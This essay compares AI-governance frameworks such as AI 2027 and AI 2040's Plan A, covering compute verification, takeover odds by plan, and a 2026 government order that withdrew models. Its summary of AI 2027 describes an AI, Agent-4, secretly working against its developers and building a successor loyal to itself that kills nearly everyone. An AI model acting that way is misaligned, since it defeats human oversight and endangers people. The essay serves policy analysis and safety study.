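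The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's own judgment, not the team's average forecast. When the team started writing, he gave roughly even odds that AI would progress at least that fast, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026). By the time they finished, his median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

The takeoff and security forecasts matter most for strategy, because takeoff speed determines how much a lead of a few months is worth and security helps determine how long the lead is. In the scenario, OpenBrain can keep out only fairly weak attackers in early 2026, and China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing OpenBrain's best model. China steals a later model in February 2027. By October, with that model and much of the country's computing power in a single project, China is only two months behind.

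### One vote and two endings

In September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. In October, someone leaks the evidence to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, knowing that China may soon catch up.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people, and the successor eventually kills nearly everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 against continuing. OpenBrain restricts Agent-4, brings in outside researchers, and builds new AIs whose reasoning people can read. The government also gives OpenBrain most of its American competitors' computing power to help it stay ahead of China.

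In both endings of AI 2027, the US leads China by two months when the committee votes. China's theft of model weights, the speed of AI progress and Agent-4's hidden goals are also the same. The endings differ in whether the leader is willing to use its lead time for safety work and, after the vote, in how many American companies are still competing.

The slowdown also succeeds only if alignment is fairly easy. OpenBrain makes its AI safe within months, and the extra chips make up for much of the lost time. If alignment took several years, China would probably overtake OpenBrain, and the same vote could lead to a different disaster. AI 2027 does not include that case.

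AI 2027 doesn't recommend its slowdown ending either. That ending is meant to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, but even there a very small group controls superintelligence. The AI Futures Project has since summarized the forecast as either extinction or irreversible concentration of power. Planners have to look for a third outcome, which a forecast doesn't need to include.

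### How the forecast has held up

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario with what had happened. Progress on measurable quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo raised to 75% in July after more data came in. Most of the other predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of finishing in 2027.

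The team's November update made its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

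All of the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate, but METR would not have been surprised if progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. Raising each figure to the power of 0.8, which turns METR's doubling into 1.7, gives a speed-up from AI of 1.2 to 2.4 times. Lifland and colleagues also used simple extrapolations from several kinds of data, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The November figure is more relevant to takeoff than the earlier grades because it measures how much AI is speeding up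 AI research.

### The agreement in Plan A

The plan assumes that, without government action, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. In 2029 the American president proposes an agreement to prevent a reckless race, and China accepts. Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, writes that China might accept because it has the same fears about losing control and disrupting society, and because it is currently behind, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

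Neither country has to trust the other. In the first year they use methods that are crude but easy to check. The owners of large data centers and their suppliers publicly declare their major purchases and sales of AI hardware. At first this applies to anyone who has bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $100 million. Within a year, it applies to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power.

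Each country also sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop training new models but can keep running their existing ones. The inspectors install devices that can detect secret training. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Alexander gives a slightly different figure, saying governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

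Like Barnett and Scher's proposals, this relies on large numbers of chips being hard to hide. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data center. But the best monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready. If governments signed an agreement in an emergency, it would have to begin with a pause in training, because inspectors could not yet check whether training was safe.

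Research restarts in 2030 under "total research transparency". Companies publish nearly everything about how they train their AI, while their customers' use of it stays private. Outsiders can then spot dangerous methods or attempts to make an AI secretly loyal to someone. Companies also have less reason to race for better algorithms because they can't keep them secret, and dozens catch up with the leaders.

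This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to protect American algorithms above almost everything else. Secrecy helps a country keep a lead, which Plan A tries to make unimportant. The plan still guards model weights closely, so theft of ideas and theft of finished models have to count as separate variables here.

Nobody can take back an algorithm published for transparency if the agreement fails. The plan therefore encourages developers to improve AI by using more chips instead of better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data center.

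The countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities until about 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. They then pause, keep these AIs in heavily guarded data centers, and use them to work on alignment. Around 2040, if the countries are confident the AIs are trustworthy, they begin to hand authority to them and resume the move toward superintelligence.

The plan includes mutually assured compute destruction to discourage either side from leaving the agreement early. China builds new data centers in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips are within reach of its rival. If the agreement collapsed, the United States and Canada would try to seize the Chinese chips, and China would destroy them first. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia. Both sides know where the targets are and have agreed to make them vulnerable, whereas MAIM requires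 states to find and sabotage a rival's project. The threat doesn't cover chips that a country has hidden.

### Hidden projects and the life of the agreement

*AI 2027* has no long agreement before superintelligence, so it did not need to cover how long one could last or whether someone could cheat on it for years. In Plan A, both questions affect how fast AI should progress.

The team estimates that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal, even if a government had skillfully diverted chips in advance. One branch of the scenario includes a secret Chinese project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, or about 0.25% of the 200 million in the world at the start of 2029.

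The authors estimate about a 10% chance that such a project will reach top-expert-level AI undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the deal will have dissolved or badly degraded by then.

A covert project would need more than ten years for work that companies in an open race could finish in about one, mainly because it would have fewer chips. If research speed depended only on computing power, a project with a thirtieth as much as the companies would need 30 years to do a year of their work. Published algorithms would shorten this considerably, which is another reason to base the plan on progress through more chips rather than better algorithms.

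The 10% estimate is weakest if someone discovers a way to build very capable AI with modest hardware, which some readers think will probably happen. AI 2040 argues that such discoveries have been rare and that Plan A gives companies less incentive to look for them. That seems a reasonable basis for a low estimate, but inspectors who count chips could do little about the remaining risk.

The estimated 50% risk of collapse is a reason not to go too slowly. If the risk were constant from 2029 to 2040, it would be about 6% a year. At that rate, the agreement would have a 73% chance of lasting five years but only a 28% chance of lasting twenty. Alexander points to the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years, and to New START, a US–Russian arms treaty that was in trouble by 2023 and expired in 2026. A longer agreement also gives a covert project more time, and chips and algorithms may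 improve until a dangerous AI no longer needs a large data center.

### What would make plans B, C, D or S the better choice

The authors also describe other ways the United States could respond. The plans are lettered much as in Greenblatt's earlier list, but Plan B now involves sabotage. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, as reported by Hamamoto, and the range of probabilities the authors give for each plan happening. Takeoff here means the period from the automation of coding to AI capable of taking over.

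| Plan | What happens | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down together | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and spends the extra time on safety | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | American laws slow development, without sabotage | 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
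| D | Companies race at nearly full speed | 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| S | Governments halt progress for at least a few years | – | – | – |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Avoiding a takeover is not enough for a good outcome, and he gives Plan A only a 42% chance of leading to a great future.

The difference between Plan A and Plan B is verification. In the Plan B story, the United States will not let foreign inspectors into its data centers, so it cannot show that it is keeping its promises. If no agreement is possible, sabotage might give the leader more time than its existing lead provides. But the sabotage has to work without starting a major war, and the authors worry that a government would carry it out and skip the slowdown.

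Plan C is attractive when the lead is longer than the time needed for safety work. It doesn't require an agreement with China or an attack on it. In the scenario, the leading company pauses reluctantly, its competitors catch up, and the companies soon persuade the president that they can spend 20% of their computing power on safety and still outpace China. C+ helps with domestic competition, because laws can slow all the American companies at once.

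Under Plan D, developers spend a small share of their resources, but at least 1%, on safety. The case for the plan is strongest if alignment is easy and whoever wins the race will use the power well. AI 2040 objects that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could let a company executive or a president become a dictator, so solving alignment would not be enough to make racing safe.

AI 2040 recommends Plan A but says that Plan S, its closest competitor, might be better. Plan S resembles the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. The choice depends mainly on how hard alignment is and how long an agreement can last. The halt in Plan S is safer if researchers could not control even top-expert AI. But it would leave researchers with only weaker AIs to study and to help them, so their work might take longer.

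Suppose, with invented numbers, that the necessary safety work takes 11 years under Plan A and 20 under Plan S. At the 6% yearly risk of collapse used earlier, Plan A's agreement has a 50% chance of lasting long enough, and Plan S's has a 28% chance. If Plan S's halt were easier to enforce and its yearly risk were only 3.4%, the two chances would be equal. AI 2040 instead predicts that a halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade.

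Kokotajlo and Greenblatt disagree about alignment more than their shared recommendation suggests. Under Plan D, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover and Greenblatt gives 55%. Under Plan A, all the estimates are between 70% and 81%. Choosing Plan A over Plan D therefore raises the chance by at least 60 percentage points by Kokotajlo's estimate, but by at most 26 by Greenblatt's. Someone more optimistic than Greenblatt might reasonably decide that the gain is too small to justify such a disruptive agreement.

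### What changes between the forecast and the plan

The table covers the whole of each scenario, and the entries are interpretations. The last three rows are additions to the usual twelve variables.

| Variable | AI 2027 | AI 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead size | Assumed: two months at the vote | Varied between plans |
| Takeoff speed | Assumed: less than a year | Varied, as something policy can change |
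| Offense–defense balance | Discussed, mainly as a threat to nuclear deterrence | Assumed: each side can destroy the other's declared chips |
| Number of near-peer developers | Varied after the vote | Varied, from one merged project to dozens of companies |
| Alignment difficulty | Assumed: solvable in months if the leader slows down | Varied, through the authors' estimates |
| Security against theft | Assumed: too weak to stop China | Varied, with public algorithms but guarded models |
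| Verification | Discussed, but mostly too late to help | Varied between plans |
| Leader's intentions | Varied, through the vote | Varied between plans, but assumed good in Plan A |
| Legitimacy | Varied, briefly | Varied, as how many countries and companies share power |
| Warning events | Assumed: a leak alerts the public | Assumed: several before the 2028 election |
| Diffusion through the economy | Assumed: behind progress inside laboratories | Assumed: very fast, even with limits |
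| States outside the leading pair | Mentioned only | Varied, as members and hosts of data centers |
| Covert projects | Absent as a threat to a long agreement | Varied |
| Duration of an agreement | Absent | Varied |
| Stockpiled computing power | Absent as a danger if a pause ends | Varied, as something both sides may have to destroy |

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* differ most in how they treat takeoff speed. *AI 2027* treats it as a fact about the technology that the characters have to deal with, while in *AI 2040* it depends on what governments do, and the difference between Plan A and Plan D is about five years. They also differ on the number of developers. The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* combines American computing power in one project, while Plan A in *AI 2040* spreads AI among many companies so that no one group can dominate.

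A comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement points out that Plan A omits the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. The commenter argues that a president who believed AI was dangerous enough to justify a deal with China would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. In Plan B, the government does merge the leading projects. But Plan A requires many independent companies, so it needs an explanation of why a frightened government would let them continue.

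### Davidson on unused computing power

Plan A limits what developers can do with their chips much more than it limits the number of chips. Under the plan, worldwide AI computing power grows from the equivalent of 200 million H100s at the start of 2029 to 60 billion in 2034. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI takeoff, compares these chips to dry tinder because developers could quickly redirect them to AI research if the agreement collapsed. The new race would then be much faster than the one the agreement had prevented. Davidson adds that without Plan A, a shortage of computing power might have prevented an intelligence explosion.

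The main proposed answer is mutually assured compute destruction, but it would have to work almost perfectly. If the two countries destroyed 99% of the chips in 2034, the remaining 1% would still equal 600 million H100s, three times the 2029 total.

Another reply is that researchers would know more about alignment by the time a race restarted. This would help if the agreement lasted for years. If it collapsed early, they would have learned less, but the stockpile of computing power would also be smaller. The danger is greatest if computing power grows quickly while safety research makes little progress, so governments would need to watch both.

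A follow-up post, *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, describes a version that limits computing power instead of algorithms. This version would reduce the stockpile and be easier to enforce, but it might also reduce the economic benefits that are supposed to keep the public in favor of the agreement. On the evidence so far, it deserves at least as much attention as the original, because it does not rely on both governments destroying nearly all of their most valuable equipment in a crisis.

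### Ngo on selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan before its release, calls its approach selective optimism. He complains that readers can't easily tell which events are recommendations to governments and which were included to make the story realistic. In the economic chapters, for example, output grows by about 50% in 2032, and American adults receive a dividend that reaches about $1 million a year by 2035. It is unclear at first whether these figures are goals, forecasts, or conditions for the plan to work.

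The authors reply that they recommend adopting Plan A and predict the effects that follow. One supplement also separates the hopeful assumptions from the realistic ones. Alexander says the basic rule is to let the United States make only good choices while other countries pursue their own interests, including by trying to obstruct it.

That rule makes the story easier to interpret, but Ngo's objection still matters for anyone using its numbers. Lifland's 72% applies only if governments attempt Plan A, which the authors think is unlikely. Rodriguez and Cox report odds of only 5–20% for Plan A or something like it, and report that Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the plan.

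Ngo also expects slower economic change. The plan's defenders say this would not affect its main recommendations, and that is largely true of inspections and limits on training. But slower growth would mean smaller dividends, so if public support for the agreement depended on those payments, the speed of diffusion would affect how long the agreement lasted.

### Whether China would accept American superiority

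Several readers think China might agree to equality with the United States but would refuse a deal that kept it permanently behind. In the scenario, the United States gets 35% of computing power and robots, China gets 20%, and the rest of the world gets 45%.

The best reply is that China would be giving up a race it expects to lose. It would gain access to American research, and its companies could catch up in everything except the number of chips. Plan A would also protect it from the sudden American dominance it fears most. Supporters add that many agreements looked impossible until shortly before governments signed them.

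This reply is convincing only while China believes it is losing. If China expected its chips to catch up within a few years, it might prefer to wait or demand a larger share. The same prospect would make American leaders less willing to wait but more worried about giving up an advantage. So the size of the lead still affects the negotiations, even though the agreement is meant to stop it from affecting safety. Each side's ideal terms may be unacceptable to the other.

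### Officials who explain away evidence

Inspectors can find a problem without anyone acting on it. One critic noticed that in Plan A's own examples of how it could fail, the monitoring often works but people still make bad decisions. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials approve an AI because they want their program to have succeeded, or a national leader decides it is time to push ahead and dares the rest of the world to object.

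Mutually assured compute destruction gives countries a reason to keep the agreement regardless of their leaders' character. It works well against one country cheating on another, but it helps little if both governments want to believe that the same unsafe AI is ready, because neither then has a reason to threaten the other's data centers.

Research transparency helps more here, because independent researchers and rival companies could publish the evidence that officials had ignored, and citizens could pressure their governments. Alexander also describes hopes that trustworthy AI forecasters would improve political decisions. But people would first have to know that the forecasters were trustworthy, which is part of what the safety research is trying to establish. A more direct remedy would be to agree in advance which test results would automatically stop further training, though companies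 would have a strong incentive to dispute the results.

### If there is less time than the plan allows

In *AI 2040*, the president proposes the agreement in 2029, about a year before AI research would otherwise become fully automated. In November 2026, most of the same authors forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If they are right, negotiations may have to start before the monitoring technology is ready and before the 2028 election, which helps build political support in the story.

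According to Hamamoto, the authors had already suggested in August 2026 that the United States might regulate its own companies before seeking an international deal. It could temporarily pause improvements to the most capable models, or require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety work that outsiders could inspect. In September, Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee that leading companies spent about half of their computing power on AI research and development, and that reducing this to roughly 10% would slow the race significantly.

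Lifland and colleagues now want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. A pause that began with American companies would also slow China to the extent that China copies them. But until China joined, the United States would again depend on the size of its lead, on how much progress China could make by itself, and on security. The update warns that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the finished model.

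## How the set of variables has grown since 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* already varied ten of the twelve variables in 2014, and Dafoe asked about all twelve in 2018. *AI 2027* later varied only three, and *AI 2040* varies nine, so frameworks have not become steadily broader. Most of the change since 2014 has been in which variables authors base their advice on.

### Eighteen frameworks side by side

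In the table, V means that an author varies the variable, A that the author assumes one value, and a dash that the variable is absent. M means that the author mentions the variable or leaves it open but gives it no real part in the argument. The last column counts the Vs. All the entries are interpretations.

| Year | Framework | Lead | Takeoff | Offense–defense | Rivals | Alignment | Theft | Verification | Intentions | Legitimacy | Warnings | Diffusion | Other states | Vs |
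|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Armstrong and colleagues | V | – | – | V | V | – | – | V | – | – | – | V | 5 |
| 2014 | Bostrom | V | V | A | V | A | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | 10 |
| 2018 | Dafoe | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | V | 12 |
| 2019–21 | Kokotajlo | V | A | A | A | V | A | – | V | – | – | V | A | 4 |
| 2023 | Emery-Xu and colleagues | V | M | M | A | V | M | M | V | – | – | – | M | 3 |
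| 2024 | Aschenbrenner | V | A | A | V | A | V | A | A | A | A | V | A | 4 |
| 2024 | Katzke and Futerman | V | A | A | A | M | V | A | V | V | A | V | A | 5 |
| 2025 | *Superintelligence Strategy* | A | A | V | A | M | V | V | A | M | A | V | V | 5 |
| 2025 | *AI 2027* | A | A | M | V | A | A | M | V | V | A | A | M | 3 |
| 2025 | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | V | V | V | A | M | V | A | V | V | V | V | M | 8 |
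| 2025 | Pavel and colleagues | V | M | V | V | V | V | A | V | V | V | V | V | 10 |
| 2026 | Sullivan and Feldman | V | V | – | V | M | V | A | A | M | M | V | A | 5 |
| 2026 | Amodei | A | A | V | A | V | A | – | V | V | V | V | V | 7 |
| 2026 | *AI 2040* | V | V | A | V | V | V | V | V | V | A | A | V | 9 |
| 2026 | Roussel and colleagues | V | – | – | A | A | – | M | V | – | M | – | M | 2 |
| 2026 | Tan | A | A | A | A | V | – | M | V | – | M | – | M | 2 |
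| 2026 | Gan | V | V | – | A | V | V | V | A | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| 2026 | Sytsma | V | V | – | A | A | – | – | M | – | V | V | M | 4 |

The 25 cells marked M are the easiest to dispute. A reader who applies RAND's test strictly would count them as absent, because a different value for the variable would not change the paper's advice. For instance, *Superintelligence Strategy* has an M for alignment difficulty because a state would have a reason to sabotage a rival's project whether alignment was easy or hard.

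The same test would also remove some of the Vs. Aschenbrenner considers leads of two months and two years but recommends extending the lead in both cases. Dafoe has a V in every column because he asks what would follow from different values, although he gives little advice that the answers could change. The 2013 model has a V for other states only because its extra teams could represent them, so one feature of the model counts twice. Kokotajlo's V for diffusion comes from varying the share of ideas that become public, which has more to do with rival developers than with the wider economy. Without Dafoe's row, Bostrom's book would still tie with the RAND scenarios by Pavel and colleagues for the most Vs.

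### Appearances before 2014

Most of the variables are older than *Superintelligence*. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked how far the history of nuclear weapons applies to AI. Some writers wanted regulation to slow AI down, to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would make this fail, and pointed to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. So takeoff speed and states outside the leading pair were already part of the debate.

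In an extended abstract, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) named three ways in which an AI race might differ from the nuclear one, including the effect of a small lead. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the American monopoly ended without a war. If AI greatly sped up research, however, a rival a few months behind could lag by many generations of technology, and the leader might be able to disarm that rival safely.

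Another difference from nuclear weapons was that developing AI could cause a catastrophe before anyone used it as a weapon. The last difference was that compliance would be harder to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialized equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch scientists and computers throughout a country. Punishing a cheat afterwards might also be impossible, because a country that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion could withstand sanctions. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to coordinate.

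They suggested two solutions, which resemble the two sides of the later debate. States could agree to develop AI more carefully and share the benefits among all powers, much as they do in Plan A. Or early AI systems might give some powers a decisive advantage, which they could use to enforce safety rules and then "go slow". Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do something similar. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, a blog post about Plan A, calls the arms control deal at its center "an old and simple idea", and the 2011 abstract supports that description.

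The next table shows when each variable first appeared in the works discussed so far, and when an author's main argument or recommendation first depended on it. The second date is a matter of judgment.

| Variable | Earliest appearance | Central place |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed | 2009, as a lack of time to supervise AI | 2011, as what makes a short lead decisive |
| States outside the leading pair | 2009, as competing jurisdictions | 2026, as members and hosts in *AI 2040* |
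| Lead size | 2011 | 2011 |
| Alignment difficulty | 2011, as the risk of an accident | 2011 |
| Verification | 2011 | 2011, and again from 2024 |
| Number of near-peer developers | 2011, as part of a planned model | 2013, in the race model |
| Offense–defense balance | 2011, as whether a lead defeats nuclear deterrence | 2025, in *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| Security against theft | 2011, as Soviet espionage | 2024, in Aschenbrenner's essay |
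| Leader's intentions | 2011, as the risk of permanent totalitarianism | 2025, in the vote in *AI 2027* |
| Warning events | 2011, as the evidence that a ban would need | 2026, in Amodei's essay |
| Diffusion | 2011, as the spread of technology between states | 2026, in Sytsma's model |
| Legitimacy | 2014, in Bostrom's remarks on world government | 2018, in Dafoe's cluster on ideal governance |

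None of the twelve variables is newer than *Superintelligence*, partly because they are broad headings that a long book can easily touch on. Narrower variables have appeared since. *Superintelligence Strategy* depends on how vulnerable data centers are to sabotage, and Sullivan and Feldman ask whether China is racing at all. Gan and *AI 2040* added how long an agreement can last, and *AI 2040* also covers the danger of stockpiled chips if the agreement fails. These last additions may have come late because authors have to consider how long an agreement will last only after proposing one in some detail.

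By 2023, *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review by Maas, listed many of these variables as ordinary research topics. It sorts strategic parameters into three groups. The technical group includes takeoff speed, alignment and early signs of a breakthrough. The deployment group covers where AI programs, chips and skilled people are, and how cautious developers are likely to be. The governance group includes public trust in developers, the effect of "warning shots" on opinion, and the laws that would apply to AI by default. A year later, Aschenbrenner's chapter assumed one value each for the leader's intentions, legitimacy and warning events, so a variable can be well known to researchers and still have no effect on an influential plan.

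### Old ideas that returned

The 2013 race model varied enmity, information and the number of teams, but later frameworks treated all three as variables less often. Ten of the seventeen later frameworks in the table fix the number of developers, seven of them at two. Race modelers kept some form of enmity, while Aschenbrenner mostly replaced it with the assumption that China is hostile regardless of what the United States does.

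The 2013 paper mostly treats information as a danger, while Plan A brings the variable back and relies on companies publishing their research. The two positions are compatible as long as Plan A's agreement keeps companies from racing. If the agreement collapsed, every developer would know how close its rivals were, and the 2013 result would again be a reason to worry.

The model that Shulman and Armstrong announced in 2011 included luck, as random noise in how long development takes. The 2013 version left it out, and Emery-Xu and colleagues put it back ten years later.

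In a 2013 footnote, Armstrong and colleagues suggested that enmity could differ from one pair of teams to another, which would let a model include allies as well as enemies. The four later race models in the table each have only two competitors, so enmity can't vary between pairs.

### What brought variables to the center

Chip export controls probably did the most to make verification a strategic variable. Shulman and Armstrong thought any serious research group could get the computing hardware it needed, and Bostrom thought a personal computer was enough. By restricting chips, the United States treated them as a bottleneck, because a government could count them and deny them to others. Inspectors can also look for chips, and both the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement and Plan A rely on this. The controls also made other countries more important. Sullivan and Feldman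 note that the United States would have to coordinate with its allies to stop China from getting around the controls.

With concern about stolen model weights, theft came to mean losing the finished product, whereas Soviet spies took only knowledge from the Manhattan Project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports severe security vulnerabilities that the United States would have to fix whether or not it launched a national project. It also reports that American data centers rely on Chinese-made components, many of which an adversary could compromise, a risk that guarding the weights does not remove.

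Cheaper imitation then showed that security was only part of the problem. Besides theft and distillation, Sullivan and Feldman mention clever training on older hardware, which better security would do little to stop. They also describe a financial effect that the race models omit. If rivals copy each breakthrough quickly, investors may lose their profits and stop funding the next one, so easy copying could slow the leader as well as help the follower.

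### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Direct government intervention became an important variable in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave a small group of companies and agencies access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so they could repair their systems. On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that asked companies to submit new models for testing 30 days before release. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) notes that the order explicitly barred mandatory licensing.

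Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

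The two sides disagreed about the reason. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. It adds that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

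The legal basis was also new. Rozenshtein thinks the department probably used a type of letter that imposes an export license requirement immediately, without public comment. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but the government had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model. It is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. An essay in the Harvard Law Review finds it unlikely that the department could have put the models themselves on its control list, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights.

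On June 26, the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the order. Fable 5 became available again on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a few partners, and the company reportedly got approval for a broad launch in early July.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The description seems fair, since two leading developers could not offer their best models freely until the government agreed. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported in October that the administration had still not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign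 governments.

### Which frameworks had a place for it

The race models had none, because each competitor in them is a single player. A company cannot disagree with its own government.

Bostrom expected governments to take over a project they believed was close to takeoff. The Commerce Department did not take over a project, and its stated concern was a product already on sale. Dafoe has a heading for "Control, Closing, and Securitization" (securitization means treating a subject as a matter of national security), and Maas lists default regulation as a parameter. These categories fit the episode but include no guidance on how a company or an ally could prepare for one.

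Five months before the order, Sullivan and Feldman wrote that the US government does not own the leading laboratories or decide what they build. They describe mainly indirect tools, such as research grants, government purchases and permits for new infrastructure. In World One, they allow wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president regulate industry for national defense. Their plan is meant to mobilize companies and would do little to help a government that wants one of them to withdraw a product.

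The story in *AI 2027* treats the leading company and the government as separate actors with different interests. *Introducing Plan A* credits *AI 2027* with predicting something like the fight over Fable.

Amodei's framework fits best because it treats legitimacy as a variable, so his essay covers both the intervention and how it can go wrong. Days before the order, he argued that the government's power to block a release should come with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The government then used such a power against his company and gave no details of its concern in its letter.

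The episode also affected several other variables. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that restrictions just before release do not slow development at the frontier. For about two and a half weeks, the best publicly available models were therefore weaker, while Anthropic's technical lead probably changed little. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it. This is a problem for Sullivan and Feldman's advice to spread American systems abroad, since a country that can suddenly lose access has a reason to prefer a Chinese model that it can download and keep. Frameworks could reasonably add a separate variable for how far the leader's own government can control it, and by what process.

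### Whether newer frameworks are broader

The four frameworks up to 2021 include a median of 7.5 variables, and the seven from 2026 include a median of 5. The drop does not show that the field has narrowed, because four of the seven recent works are mathematical models, while the four older ones include a long book and a research agenda.

Comparing works of the same kind is fairer. The first of the two scenarios includes three variables, and the second, published fifteen months later, includes nine. Among essays in favor of an American lead, the count rose from four in Aschenbrenner's to seven in Amodei's, though the first count covers only one chapter. Among works critical of racing, it rose from five to eight. The older grid has ten variables and the newer one has five. The 2013 race model has five, the 2023 model has three, and the three 2026 models have two, two and five. With so few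 works of each kind, we can conclude only that plans and essays have probably become broader and models have not.

The variables can also change while their number stays the same. Gan's model and the 2013 model each have five variables, but they share only lead size and alignment difficulty. Gan added takeoff speed, theft and verification, and fixed the number of developers at two. A government that used only Gan's model could work out how long a pause might hold between two countries, but not what would happen if a third country started its own project.

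## Variables that most frameworks leave out

An omitted variable matters to an actor if a different value for it would change the advice to that actor. For example, a third country's AI project matters a good deal to a government negotiating a pause of several years, but hardly at all to a company planning to pause for a month.

Only five of the eighteen frameworks vary verification, and only five vary the offense–defense balance. But the effects of these two variables on strategic advice are already familiar, as are those of takeoff speed and the number of developers. The next variables to consider are warning events (varied in six frameworks), states outside the leading pair (seven) and legitimacy (eight).

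Thirteen frameworks vary the leader's intentions, so most frameworks don't leave this variable out. But many of the thirteen assume the leader has a single set of intentions, although people inside a company or government may disagree. Fourteen frameworks vary the size of the lead, but few cover how accurately anyone can measure it.

### How well anyone can measure the lead

Most public estimates of the lead compare models that anyone can buy or download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score and counts back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

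When Kimi's weights came out on November 4, the lag was only 64 days. The lag grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the same method can give two months or three, depending on the date. The estimate also depends on the choice of test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), for example, estimates a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.

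None of these figures covers unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) writes that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to the report, an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

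It is tempting to conclude that the real lead is much longer than three months. But followers may be holding models back as well, and Mills describes only two American companies. The relationship is:

Real lead = public lead + leader's unreleased progress − follower's unreleased progress

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public lead is three months and the leader's unreleased model adds another four. The real lead is six months if the follower's unreleased model is worth one month, but only two if it is worth five. A leader could pause for three months of safety work and stay ahead in the first case but not in the second. Barnett and Scher's advice on whether to pause alone therefore depends on the real lead, which the leader may not know. Aschenbrenner would recommend a longer lead either way.

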